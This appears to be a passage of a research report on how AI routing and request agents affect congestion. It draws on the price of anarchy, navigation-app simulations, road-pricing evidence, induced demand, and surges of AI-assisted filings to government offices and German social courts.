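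For queues, this means that doubling the capacity of every server helps at least as much as a perfect planner would, if demand stays the same. The price of anarchy can still exceed 2, as the last two rows of the table show. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) incorrectly describes the theorem as showing that it is at most 2.

### The world before agents and the world after

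The price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with an ideal that no city has reached. Someone deciding whether to release a routing agent instead needs the total effect, T(1), whose baseline is traffic before the agent, when drivers relied on habit, road signs and advice from friends.

The price of anarchy limits the harm agents can do. Before drivers used agents, their total travel time was at least the minimum possible. If agents bring traffic to an equilibrium, the new total is at most the price of anarchy times that minimum. So with linear delays and the same number of trips, agents can lengthen the average journey by at most a third. But with the same ratio, agents could make journeys much longer, much shorter or no different.

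Suppose all 4,000 drivers had known about the shortcut for years. Their journeys would already take 80 minutes, and an agent that pointed out the shortcut would change nothing. T(1) would be zero instead of a loss of 15 minutes, although the price of anarchy would still be 1.24. In general, if people already route themselves at equilibrium, agents that do the same for them have little effect on the total.

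Agents do harm when people's habits happen to spread the load well. In Pigou's example, suppose the long road takes an hour and half the drivers use it out of habit. The average journey is then 45 minutes, the best possible. Agents would correctly tell those drivers that the short road is faster, and everyone's journey would end up taking 60 minutes.

The same agents help when habit spreads drivers badly. Suppose that two identical roads each take x hours when a fraction x of drivers use them, and that 80% of drivers take one road out of habit. The average journey is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 hours, or about 41 minutes. Agents would move drivers to the emptier road until traffic on the two was equal, which would cut the average to 30 minutes, the best a planner could do. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the equilibrium is always the best arrangement when the delay on every road is proportional to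 its traffic.

Much therefore depends on how close people already are to equilibrium. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, consider real urban traffic likely to be closer to an equilibrium than to the planner's optimum. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, looked for direct evidence in the school journeys of thousands of students in Singapore, who wore sensors for a week. They compared students who left the same neighbourhood at about the same time, for the same school, by the same means of transport. Among those who were not the fastest in their group, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest. (This excludes the largest 5% of gaps, some of which came from sensor errors.) About 94% of the students who used the same means of transport every day also took the same route.

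These students seem to have settled into routines that were good but not perfect. An agent might save one of them a few minutes, but the data can't show whether it would save time for all of them, because the fastest student's route might slow down if the others took it too.

The price of anarchy also assumes a fixed number of trips. If agents make trips or requests easier and people make more of them, the equilibrium and the optimum both get worse, but the ratio between them may hardly change.

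### Ratios in real road networks

The worst cases require a particular combination of roads and traffic that most cities don't have most of the time. Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, calculated the ratio for the main roads of Boston, London and New York at different volumes of traffic. In all three cities, it was 1 in light traffic, rose and fell irregularly at intermediate volumes, and returned to 1 in heavy traffic.

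Pigou's example follows a simpler version of this pattern. If the original amount of traffic is 1, the ratio is also 1 when traffic is below 0.5, because everyone takes the short road and a planner would send them there too. The ratio climbs to 4/3 when traffic reaches 1, then drops to 1.14 at twice that amount and 1.03 at ten times. At ten times, most drivers must use the long road whether they choose for themselves or a planner assigns their routes.

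Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved in *When is selfish routing bad?* that in every network whose delays are polynomials, such as the engineers' fourth-power formula, the ratio approaches 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy. They also showed that this doesn't hold for all delays, by building a network of three parallel roads where delays rise smoothly but at an oscillating rate and the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

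They also calculated the ratio for Sioux Falls, a city in South Dakota whose road network is a standard test case. It was 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, then rose, and then fell steadily. At the city's median traffic of about 360,000 trips an hour, it was roughly 1.005, so a planner who controlled every car could save drivers only half a percent of their time. By the argument above, agents that brought this modelled traffic to equilibrium could not add more than half a percent to the average journey time, whatever drivers had been doing before. However, a ratio near 1 in heavy traffic does not show that the roads are working well, because they may be so full that even perfect planning would not help.

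Estimates from observed journeys are higher but harder to interpret. Monnot and colleagues put the ratio for their Singapore students between 1.11 and 1.22. It was about 1 for students who used public transport. For those who went by car, it was 1.40 against the best times in heavy traffic and 1.94 against the best times in light traffic. The best times came from Google's directions service, which gives the fastest route for one traveller at a time. The ratio therefore differs from the price of anarchy as theorists define it, because a planner might not be able to give every student the best time at once. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues treat the Singapore figures as an upper estimate.

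Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, developed a way to estimate the ratio from traffic speeds recorded every minute of 2012 on 13,000 road segments in Eastern Massachusetts. Speeds alone don't show where each driver is going or how delay depends on traffic. The researchers therefore look for the delay curves under which the observed traffic is closest to an equilibrium, adjust their estimates of where people are going, and then compute what a planner could achieve. The method is sensible for estimating the ratio, but it assumes that drivers are near equilibrium, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how much difference agents would make.

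### Whether learning agents settle at equilibrium

All of these ratios describe populations that have reached an equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask whether agents that learn from experience would reach one, and their answer is mixed.

The equilibria that produce the 5/2 limit are unstable. In the network of three towns, each of the four drivers would take exactly as long if they alone switched from the slow arrangement to a direct road. If any one of them switches, at least one of the others can then save two hours by switching too. Piliouras and colleagues prove that learners with ordinary, smooth learning rules almost never end up at such an unstable equilibrium. In their simulations of this network, drivers who start near the slow arrangement stay there for a while and then move to the direct roads. The 5/2 limit is therefore too pessimistic for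 small groups of learners. The 4/3 in Pigou's example still applies, because the inefficient equilibrium there is the only one.

They also show that the limits require that neither constant in ax + b is negative. A machine might take one second per job and need another second to reset between jobs. With x jobs the delay is 2x − 1 seconds, which is positive whenever anyone uses the machine, but b is −1. Once such delays are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two agents and two options. In one of their examples, the agents must choose different options to avoid a clash. One way of dividing the options gives each agent a delay of 1, the other gives each a delay of w, and a clash gives each a delay of w + 1. If they start with the slower division, neither will move alone, because that would cause a clash. The ratio is w, which can be as large as one likes.

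Their most worrying result for large populations concerns agents that react too strongly. On two identical roads whose delay rises as the power p of traffic, an even split is both the equilibrium and the best arrangement, so the price of anarchy is 1. Each day the agents shift towards whichever road was faster the day before. They settle at the even split if they shift cautiously, but if they shift too far, they overshoot, which makes the other road faster, and they overshoot back the next day. As the reactions get stronger, the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, which is twice for linear delays and 16 times for the fourth-power delays common in traffic models.

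What counts as too strong depends on the number of drivers. In the linear case, if the delay on a road equals the number of cars on it, the split becomes unstable when the number of drivers times their learning rate exceeds about 4. With a learning rate of 1%, 100 drivers would settle down but 1,000 identical drivers would not, so a test on the smaller group would not reveal the problem. By the formula, more than 99% of the 1,000 drivers would end up on the same road each day, switching together, and their average journey would take almost twice as long as necessary.

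A designer could lower the learning rate, but she would need to know how many agents there will be and how steeply delays rise with traffic. These results also concern simple mathematical learning rules. Agents built on language models may react differently, and in the experiments with GPT-4o, the format of the agents' history affected how closely they approached equilibrium.

Some learners do better when they don't reach equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues simulated trial-and-error learners in a Braess network. Without intervention, these agents did not all settle on the shortcut, and their average journeys were shorter than at equilibrium. A more capable agent would learn that the shortcut was faster and take it.

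### Tolls and recommendations

A planner who can't direct drivers can still charge them. The right charge for a road is the delay that one more driver causes to everyone else on it. If the delay is c(x), that is

toll = x·c′(x)

where c′(x), the slope of the delay, is the extra time each user spends because of one more car, and x is the number of users who spend it. Economists call this a marginal-cost toll. Pigou proposed the idea, and Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in 1956 that it works: if the planner sets each toll at its value in the best arrangement, that arrangement becomes an equilibrium.

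In the 4,000-driver network, the best arrangement puts 2,250 cars on each narrow road. Each extra car there delays each of the others by a hundredth of a minute, so the toll is the sum drivers consider worth 2,250/100 = 22.5 minutes. The motorways and the shortcut are free, because extra cars don't slow traffic on them. A driver who takes the shortcut spends 45 minutes travelling and pays two tolls, while a driver on either of the old routes spends 67.5 minutes and pays one. Both totals are equivalent to 90 minutes, so nobody gains by switching, and the average travel time falls from 80 minutes to 64.7.

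So far the drivers are worse off, since each used to lose 80 minutes and now loses the equivalent of 90. They benefit only if the city refunds the tolls or spends the money on something they value. The average toll is worth about 25.3 minutes, so an equal refund would reduce each driver's loss to the equivalent of 64.7 minutes.

Tolls set by a cruder rule can make matters worse. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) reports simulations of 14,178 trips on a simplified map of Zurich, in which the price of anarchy tended to rise at first as the toll rate increased and fall only later. The toll rate at which it peaked depended on how the analysts compared costs between groups of users. Carissimo and colleagues add that successful road pricing has worked mainly by persuading people to drive less, and that its effect on route choice is harder to establish. Software agents that compare prices on every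 trip might respond to tolls more precisely than people do.

A planner might also control part of the traffic and let the rest choose their own routes. In Pigou's example, sending a quarter of the drivers down the long road lowers the average cost from 1 to about 0.81. Roughgarden proved that when all routes run side by side, a planner who controls a share γ of the traffic can keep the total cost to at most 1/γ times the optimum, or twice the optimum with half the traffic, however steeply delays rise with traffic. No such guarantee exists for networks in general.

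Zhang and colleagues propose that navigation software recommend the routes that are best for the population as a whole, but some drivers could do better by ignoring the advice. Carissimo and colleagues tried to address this problem with agents that learn how to respond to recommendations. Before each trip, a central system sends every agent a signal, which can be arbitrary, such as a colour. The agent keeps a separate estimate of each route's value for each signal. It takes the route it estimates to be best for the signal it received and updates that estimate after the trip. The system's choice of signal therefore determines which estimates the agent uses and updates.

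They tested this in a Braess network where the average travel time is 1.5 in the best arrangement and 2 at equilibrium. Populations ranged from 100 to 900 agents, and each simulation ran for 10,000 rounds. With three signals, the system did about as well as no recommendations, but with 93 it brought the population very close to the best arrangement. Random signals were worse than none, and with three of them the agents ended up at the equilibrium. Signals that never change have no effect, because each agent uses only one set of estimates and learns as if it had received no signal.

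The method rests on strong assumptions. The central system needs access to every agent's estimates and must have the best arrangement in advance, which Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The network has only three routes. Most importantly, the method works only if the agents learn poorly enough to be misled. When the others split evenly between the two old routes, an agent's travel time is 1 on the shortcut and 1.5 on its own route, so the system has to keep the agent overestimating the shortcut's travel time. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that signals could not steer agents that are guaranteed to learn the best action eventually. They also warn that an operator could use the same technique to steer agents towards its own goals.

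## Evidence from real roads and navigation apps

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze look for the best route for each user, and they reached much of the population years before agents built on language models. According to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023), Google Maps had over 2 billion monthly users by 2022, and Gaode Map had 730 million in China. These apps are therefore the best existing case of software that helps each driver separately while many others use it too.

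Researchers broadly agree that navigation apps change which roads people use, but they disagree about the total effect on traffic. In some studies traffic keeps improving as more drivers use an app, while in others the benefit peaks when only some of them do. Both results come from simulations, because researchers can set the share of drivers who use an app in a simulated city but not in a real one.

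### Shorter journeys and busier side streets

*Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, by Thai, Laurent and Bayen, models Los Angeles traffic with two groups of drivers. App users take the fastest route. The others know less about the road network and current traffic, so they favour big roads, which they consider safe and quick. The researchers raised the share of app users and calculated the equilibrium at each share.

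Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) reports their main figures. As app use rose, total driving time and distance both fell. But the distance driven on low-capacity roads tripled, rising by 340,000 miles per hour of traffic, while the distance on high-capacity roads fell by only 10%. Small streets normally carry so little traffic that a modest share of the motorway's cars can congest them. An average over drivers also leaves out the people who live on those streets.

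In a Berkeley dissertation, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) ran a similar model of Los Angeles with 96,077 pairs of starting points and destinations, raising the share of drivers with an app from 0 to 100% one percentage point at a time. On one busy trip, from near Compton to just north of Burbank, almost all app users took a shortcut through Pasadena when few drivers had an app. Once 35% of drivers had one, the shortcut was no faster than the main alternatives, and at higher shares app users abandoned it.

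*The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's simulation of Salt Lake City, in which Google's own routing cut average travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%.

### Simulations in which the benefit peaks

Cornacchia and colleagues' own results are more mixed. They simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, taking app users' routes directly from six routing services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The other drivers followed the simulator's fastest route, with small random errors to represent their imperfect knowledge of the roads. The researchers ran an adoption sweep, raising the share of drivers using an app from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and running each step ten times with different drivers using the app.

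They measured how well traffic flowed by carbon dioxide per vehicle, which rises when cars queue or keep stopping and starting. In light traffic, most services cut emissions, and cut them further as more drivers followed the advice. In heavy traffic, the results depended on the city and the service. The largest cut in Florence came when 70–80% of drivers used an app. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19–22%. In Rome, the share of drivers that gave the lowest emissions ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's eco-routing, which is meant to save fuel. At high adoption in Rome, emissions were 9.1% higher with Bing Maps than with no app, and 2.2% higher with Google Maps.

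High adoption also concentrated traffic. At full adoption, the number of road segments with any traffic fell by 12–14% in Florence, 10–14% in Rome and 4–7% in Milan. Motorways and other major roads make up about 6% of the three networks, but their share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. Cornacchia and colleagues think Rome did worst because the apps sent drivers there to roads that were already busy, while in Florence they sent drivers to a main road that had room for them.

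The researchers caution that comparing app users with other drivers understates the apps' impact, because the two groups affect each other. The sweep largely avoids this problem by averaging over all vehicles.

In a simulation of part of Fremont, near San Francisco, traffic also flowed best when only some drivers used a navigation app. The simulation covered about 130,000 vehicles between 2 and 8 p.m. in a district where commuters leave a crowded motorway for local roads. App users could change route mid-journey as travel times changed, while other drivers kept to their original route. Across runs that varied the share of app users in steps of ten percentage points, delays and queues were smallest when the share was 30–60%. Traffic flowed poorly when nobody used an app and when 90% or 100% of drivers did.

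Cabannes describes a likely reason in a simulation of the I-210, a motorway near Los Angeles. The simulated app updated its travel times every minute but did not forecast where its own users would go. It sent drivers to a road that looked clear, and so many arrived that the road became congested. Once adoption reached about 30% on the route he studied, the app's estimates became less reliable.

### Why the simulations disagree

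Thai and colleagues found that navigation apps move traffic onto small roads, while Cornacchia and colleagues found that they move it onto big ones. Each result depends largely on where the team assumed drivers go without an app. In Thai and colleagues' Los Angeles model, these drivers are assumed to prefer big roads, so an app can do little except move traffic to smaller ones. In Cornacchia and colleagues' Italian simulations, they start from the simulator's fastest route, which shares only 52–63% of its roads with the apps' suggestions and uses main roads less.

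Cabannes shows that whether an app helps or harms can also depend on the baseline. In his example, 100 drivers travel from A to D through B, C or both. If we take his unit of time as ten minutes, the roads from A to B and from C to D each take 10 + x/10 minutes, where x is the number of cars on that road. The roads from A to C and from B to D always take 20 minutes, and a link from B to C takes 2.5 minutes.

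If drivers without an app know only the route that uses the link, A–B–C–D, all 100 of them take it and each journey lasts 42.5 minutes. When an app tells its users about the other two roads, they spread out and everyone's journey gets shorter. If drivers without an app instead know every road except the link, they split evenly between the two outer routes and take 35 minutes. When the app tells its users about the link, everyone's journey gets longer, as in Braess's paradox.

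| Adoption share | Others know only the route over the link: user / non-user | Others know every road but the link: user / non-user |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 40 / 42.5 min | 32.5 / 35 min |
| 25% | 38.75 / 40 min | 35 / 36.25 min |
| 50% or more | 37.5 / 37.5 min | 37.5 / 37.5 min |

Both cases have the same roads and the same final journey time. They also have the same direct effect, D(p), at each adoption share: a saving of 2.5 minutes for the first user, 1.25 minutes at 25% adoption and nothing from 50% onwards. But the total effect of universal use, T(1), is a saving of 5 minutes in one case and a delay of 2.5 minutes in the other.

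The simulations also differ in how the app's advice responds to the traffic it causes. In the Los Angeles model, app users spread out until no route is faster than another. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes on a future date, so the advice reflected typical traffic, not the cars in the simulation. As adoption rose, more drivers received the same advice, however full the road became. This probably overstates the harm a live app would do, since it would start to suggest other roads once the first one slowed down. The Fremont and I-210 simulations fall in between, because their advice responds to current traffic but doesn't account for the traffic it will cause.

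An app that forecast its users' movements might avoid overshooting and so reduce the peak, but the resulting equilibrium could still be worse than what drivers had before.

Toso and colleagues use a mathematical model to describe another way apps could do harm. In the model, drivers choose between two routes, and each road can take in only a limited number of cars an hour. Suppose that 5,000 cars set out every hour and each route has room for 3,000. Drivers without the app split evenly between the routes, so everyone gets through if no one uses it. If one route is faster even when it is full, every app user will choose it. Once more than 20% of drivers use the app, over 3,000 cars an hour head for the faster route, and the excess cars queue at the start. If everyone uses the app, 2,000 cars an hour join the queue while the other route stays empty.

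This happens only if most app users follow the advice and the app, as in the model, compares driving times on the two routes without counting the wait to get onto them. A real app that counted that wait would send some drivers onto the other route.

### Traffic counts on the I-210

Data from real roads support the finding that traffic has moved to smaller streets, but they do not establish how much of this shift the apps caused. Cabannes compared the I-210 motorway with four parallel routes that Google Maps often suggested. Between 2013 and 2017, evening rush-hour traffic leaving the motorway rose by half at one exit and tripled at another. From 2014 to 2015, journeys on the parallel routes came to take about 20% longer, an increase of roughly five minutes, while the same trip by motorway still took about 15 minutes.

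So the side roads got slower and the motorway got no faster. Cabannes suggests that too few drivers may have left the motorway to make a difference there, or that other drivers whom congestion had put off may have taken their place.

Some of the extra traffic may have come from growth in the area. A counter at an exit records how many cars pass, but not where they are going or whether their drivers are using an app. Travel times on all five routes also became nearly equal between 4 and 5 p.m. one afternoon in March 2014, which Cabannes takes as evidence of app use. But commuters who knew the roads from experience could produce the same pattern.

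Tracking whole journeys gives a better measure of cut-through traffic, meaning cars that pass through a neighbourhood without starting or stopping there. Cabannes cites a count in Fremont in which 10% of the afternoon rush-hour traffic that would normally take the motorway used two local roads instead. On one street in nearby Pleasanton, 84% of the traffic was cut-through. But neither figure is compared with traffic on the same streets before the apps. The app companies have journey data, but Cabannes knew of no city traffic department in the United States or Europe that had it for its whole network.

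### Leonia, New Jersey

Leonia is a small borough a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, which leads into New York. Its mayor, Judah Zeigler, told CBS News that one local road to the bridge normally carried 4,000 vehicles a day, but 12,000 whenever there was trouble on the bridge or the highways. The police chief blamed navigation apps, according to WNYC News' *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). From 22 January 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets during the morning and evening rush hours to anyone who did not live or have business in the borough, and it planned to fine violators $200.

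A judge declared the ban void that August because the closures affected a state road and the state's transport department had not approved them (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). Leonia passed new versions, but the department's commissioner rejected them in 2020, and an appeal court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2022).

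The commissioner's reasons complicate the usual story about Leonia. She concluded from the state's traffic counts that drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge did not cause the borough's rush-hour traffic patterns. She also found that the closures would create more traffic problems and hazards. Leonia had relied on a traffic report from 1998, long before smartphones. WNYC News notes that drivers had been using the borough as a detour for decades.

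The appeal court did not decide the traffic question itself, because it defers to the department's expertise unless a decision is unreasonable. Apps may plausibly have made the worst days worse, since a blocked bridge is the kind of event that would lead an app to send thousands of drivers the same way. But the public record does not show how many of the 12,000 vehicles the mayor cited were following an app and how many of their drivers already knew the way.

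### Closing roads in Seoul and New York

Evidence for Braess's paradox on real roads has a similar weakness. People often cite two cities where traffic seemed to improve after a road closed. Seoul began to demolish the Cheonggye Expressway, an elevated road through the city centre, in 2003, and traffic reportedly improved. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and the traffic jam many people expected did not happen.

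Braess's paradox concerns the same drivers making the same trips. If a closure leads some people to take the bus, travel at another time or stay at home, traffic can speed up simply because there are fewer cars. Seoul reorganised its bus system in 2004, while the work was still under way. In New York, Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, and drivers who feared a jam may have stayed away. To show that the paradox was responsible, researchers would need to know that the number and timing of trips had stayed the same, which they can't learn by comparing speeds before and after.

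Researchers can hold the number of trips fixed in a calculation. Youn, Gastner and Jeong, who estimated the price of anarchy for Boston, London and New York, also removed streets one at a time from their models of the three cities. Most closures made journeys longer, but in each city a few shortened the average journey. This makes the paradox credible on real street layouts. The result is still a prediction from a model in which every driver takes the fastest route, and it doesn't establish that either famous closure was an example of the paradox.

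### Google's experiment in ten cities

The strongest field evidence comes from six months of tests by Google in ten large US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments that were often congested. Google Maps gave its normal advice on some days, and on others it steered drivers away from those segments if another route would take about as long.

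The whole city switched between the two kinds of advice at the same time, so interference between drivers could not hide part of the effect. Alternating the days also avoids many of the problems with before-and-after comparisons, because traffic growth or a new bus route affects both kinds of day.

Fewer than 2% of trips received different advice. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. The gain across all affected roads was about 0.5% at the busiest times. Drivers who didn't use the app benefited too.

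These gains are small, but the change that produced them was also small. They show that the app's normal advice left some avoidable congestion. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that choosing routes for the good of all drivers could bring much larger gains, cutting the time lost in congestion by up to 30% and saving each traveller between one and three minutes.

The experiment doesn't show whether navigation apps have made traffic better or worse overall. Drivers used Google Maps on every day of the test, so Arora and Kreidieh compared two kinds of advice at the existing adoption share and measured neither D(p) nor T(p). Because the advice switched from day to day, people also had little time to notice that the roads were faster and start driving more.

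## Induced demand when agents make requests cheap

People do more of something when it becomes faster or easier. Economists call the extra use induced demand. Google's experiment in ten cities gave it little time to appear, but transport economists have studied it for decades because it determines whether a city can relieve congestion by building roads. The same question arises when an AI agent makes it easier to send requests to a benefits office, a court or a regulator.

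### Why new lanes fill up

In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that traffic on a city's highways grows to fill whatever space the city adds. Duranton and Turner (2011) tested this in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, using government data on roads and traffic in 228 US metropolitan areas from 1983, 1993 and 2003.

Simple comparisons can't show how much traffic new roads cause. Over those 20 years the average area's interstate lanes grew by about 12%, while the distance people drove on them more than doubled, so most of the growth must have had other causes, such as a larger population. Comparing areas with one another overstates the effect of new roads if planners build them where traffic is already growing and would have come anyway, and understates it if they build them to revive declining cities.

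Duranton and Turner therefore compared areas with similar populations, terrain and climates. They also compared each area with itself at different dates, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same. Finally, they predicted which areas would have more highways by using old maps of the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, railway lines in 1898, and an early plan for the interstate network. An explorer in 1840 could not have been responding to traffic in 1983, so if areas on those routes have more driving today, the extra highways are the likely reason. The argument fails if an old railway affects modern traffic in some other way, such as by having made a city larger, so the analysis has to hold such characteristics constant.

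Duranton and Turner concluded that driving on interstates rises in proportion to the length of the lanes (an elasticity of about 1), so 10% more lanes bring about 10% more driving and each lane ends up as busy as before. The extra driving came from residents who drove more, from commercial traffic and from people who moved to areas with more roads. New lanes drew little traffic away from other roads. They also found no evidence that public transport reduces driving, which fits the same explanation, because other drivers would replace any who switched to a new train.

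The evidence for this "law" is not conclusive. Earlier studies of states and counties generally put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.5, adding 10% more lanes would increase driving by about 5%, so each lane would carry nearly 5% fewer cars. Duranton and Turner argue that those studies did not properly separate cause from effect, but they could apply their own historical method only to interstates. They think the elasticity is probably slightly lower for other major city roads. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal later studied 545 European cities and also concluded that new highway lanes do not relieve congestion in the long run, though they found considerably less extra traffic in cities that charge drivers to use roads.

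### Cheaper requests to an office of the same size

In Duranton and Turner's simple model of induced demand, people add trips until the value of one more trip equals the average time and money a trip takes. New lanes make trips faster at first, so people drive more until the roads slow down again. Even if driving grows in proportion to the new lanes (an elasticity of 1), the city gains something, because more people make the trips they want, at about the old speed.

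Unlike a new lane, which adds capacity, an agent makes it easier for users to send requests but doesn't add staff to the office that handles them. The extra requests make waits longer than before, and waiting replaces form-filling as what discourages people from asking.

Suppose residents apply to a council for housing support. Each would pay £40 to avoid the effort of applying and £1 to avoid each day of waiting. Many value an answer at £60, so they keep applying until the wait reaches 20 days, when the effort and the wait together offset that value. Agents then reduce the effort so much that residents would pay only £5 to avoid it. More residents apply, and if enough of them value an answer at £60, the wait grows to 55 days, when the effort and the wait offset that value again.

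Before agents, a resident who values an answer at £200 gained £200 − £40 − £20 = £140 by applying. The first such resident to use an agent gains £175, so an early trial would find a benefit of £35. Once everyone uses one, she gains £200 − £5 − £55 = £140, the same as before. Without an agent she would now gain only £105, so the direct effect, D(p), is still £35, but the total effect for her is zero.

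If fewer residents were on the verge of applying, the wait would grow less, and users would keep part of the £35 that the agent saves them in effort. But a long wait harms some people more than others. If a resident is about to lose her home and each day of waiting costs her £3, the extra 35 days cost her £105, three times what the agent saves her.

### Small increases near full load

How much longer people wait depends on how busy the office already is. The 1/(u − x) formula for servers also gives the average time between sending an office a request and receiving an answer, where u is the office's capacity and x is the number of incoming requests, both now counted per day. The table applies the formula to an office that can handle 100 requests in an eight-hour day.

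| Requests received per day | Average time in days | Average time in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 10 minutes |
| 80 | 0.05 | 24 minutes |
| 92 | 0.125 | 1 hour |
| 95 | 0.2 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 99 | 1 | 8 hours |
| 100 or more | no limit | no limit |

A 15% rise in requests, from 80 a day to 92, makes the average time two and a half times as long. A 15% rise from 50 requests a day adds less than two minutes. At 100 requests a day the office has no spare time to recover from a busy morning, so the backlog grows without limit. At 110 it grows by ten requests a day, and after a year of 250 working days the office is 25 days behind.

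Longer requests also increase delays, because staff can handle fewer of them each day. If the office still receives 80 requests a day but each takes 15% longer to read and answer, its capacity falls from 100 to about 87, and the average time rises to nearly 70 minutes. The office could keep up with either longer requests or more of them, but if requests become both 15% longer and 15% more numerous, it receives 92 a day and can handle only about 87, so its backlog grows by about five requests a day.

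The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the time each one takes to handle follows an exponential distribution, and that one server handles a single queue. It also assumes that nobody gives up and that staff work at the same pace however long the queue. If every request took the same time to handle, the wait before staff started on it would be half as long. If thousands of agents filed on the morning a new scheme opened, the wait would be much longer. Real offices also sort requests by urgency, hire temporary staff or answer less carefully. The exact minutes therefore matter less than the steep rise in waiting time near full load, which occurs in many kinds of queue.

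This steepness makes it hard to predict the effect of mass adoption from a small trial. Suppose each person who uses an agent sends 50% more requests, so the office receives 80(1 + 0.5p) a day when a share p of people use one. Going from no users to 10% adds six minutes to the average time. A straight-line projection adds another 24 minutes by 50% adoption, but at 50% the office receives 100 requests a day and the backlog grows without limit. Comparing users with non-users would not reveal the delay at any level of adoption, because both groups wait in the same queue.

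Many public services have little spare capacity to absorb such an increase. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) attributes this to tight budgets, inefficiency and laws that require agencies to keep overheads low.

### Surges in requests to governments

Schmitz and colleagues use "agentic flooding" to mean a rise in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that puts a service under substantial strain. They searched for cases in 12 countries, including Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They covered the same 13 areas of government in each, from benefits and tax to public consultations.

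A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be flooded with requests. Other model runs gathered evidence on each service and reviewed it critically, and a human reviewer approved every case in the final collection. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a government body or reputable outside source that blamed AI for the change. Only 84 of the 2,288 candidates met all three requirements, and most of the rest failed because nobody had publicly attributed a surge to AI.

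In 58 of the 84 cases, government officials themselves blamed AI. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. An office that counted only requests would therefore miss much of the extra work. In 87% of cases, language models helped people write legally sophisticated text with little effort, and the people then did most of the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own. The changes so far are mostly the result of easier writing, and agents that also fill in forms, submit them and follow up would remove more of the effort.

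Similar cases have appeared outside the courts. Australia's government blamed AI for a wave of freedom of information requests. In Brazil, some people tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Berlin's data protection authority received 8,436 submissions between January and November 2025 and linked the rise in their number to chatbots that helped people write complaints, according to heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority*.

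This method can show that many officials have noticed a similar change, but not how much of it AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal or statistical claims. Only 25 of their cases include figures on volume over time, and some of those figures began rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The collection may also favour cases where officials can recognise AI use. They can easily attribute a 40-page letter with invented court rulings to a chatbot, while a short online form that an agent completed looks like any other.

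A proposed risk matrix is meant to predict which services will be flooded with requests next. It scores each service on how likely flooding is and how severe it would be. Flooding is more likely if capable agents are cheap, if they can use the service's website, if applying used to take a lot of effort, and if a successful request is valuable. It is more severe if the service cannot expand quickly, if the law requires staff to examine every request, or if the budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply. On this reasoning, tax returns and court claims are among the most exposed, though a limit of one return per person would protect a tax office from repeated filings. The matrix is based mainly on theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested how well it predicts new ones.

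### The German social courts

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants don't need a lawyer and seldom pay court costs, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). Someone who can't wait for a full ruling can file an urgent application for a provisional one. Ordinary suits rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%, according to a German judges' journal survey cited by the same newspaper.

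Urgent applications rose by 55% in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026) by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. Schmitz and colleagues describe the 55% as a rise in caseload, but it refers only to urgent proceedings. Ordinary suits in the state rose by 9.3%, from 60,671 to 66,308, according to the official table in Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The new total was still lower than in any year from 2014 to 2021.

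Sozialgericht Duisburg, one of the state's eight social courts, received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up from 705 the year before, according to its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). The increase began in the second half of the year, and many of the applicants had no lawyer. The court links the increase largely to AI. Its judges regularly find invented laws and rulings in these filings, which are often so long that the legal point is hard to identify.

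| Duisburg social court | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent applications received | 705 | 1,080 |
| Ordinary suits received | 8,865 | 9,770 |
| All cases completed | 11,275 | 10,375 |
| Judges, full-time equivalent | 31.33 | 29.43 |
| Cases pending at year's end | 10,831 | 11,305 |
| Average duration of a suit | 14.8 months | 13.65 months |

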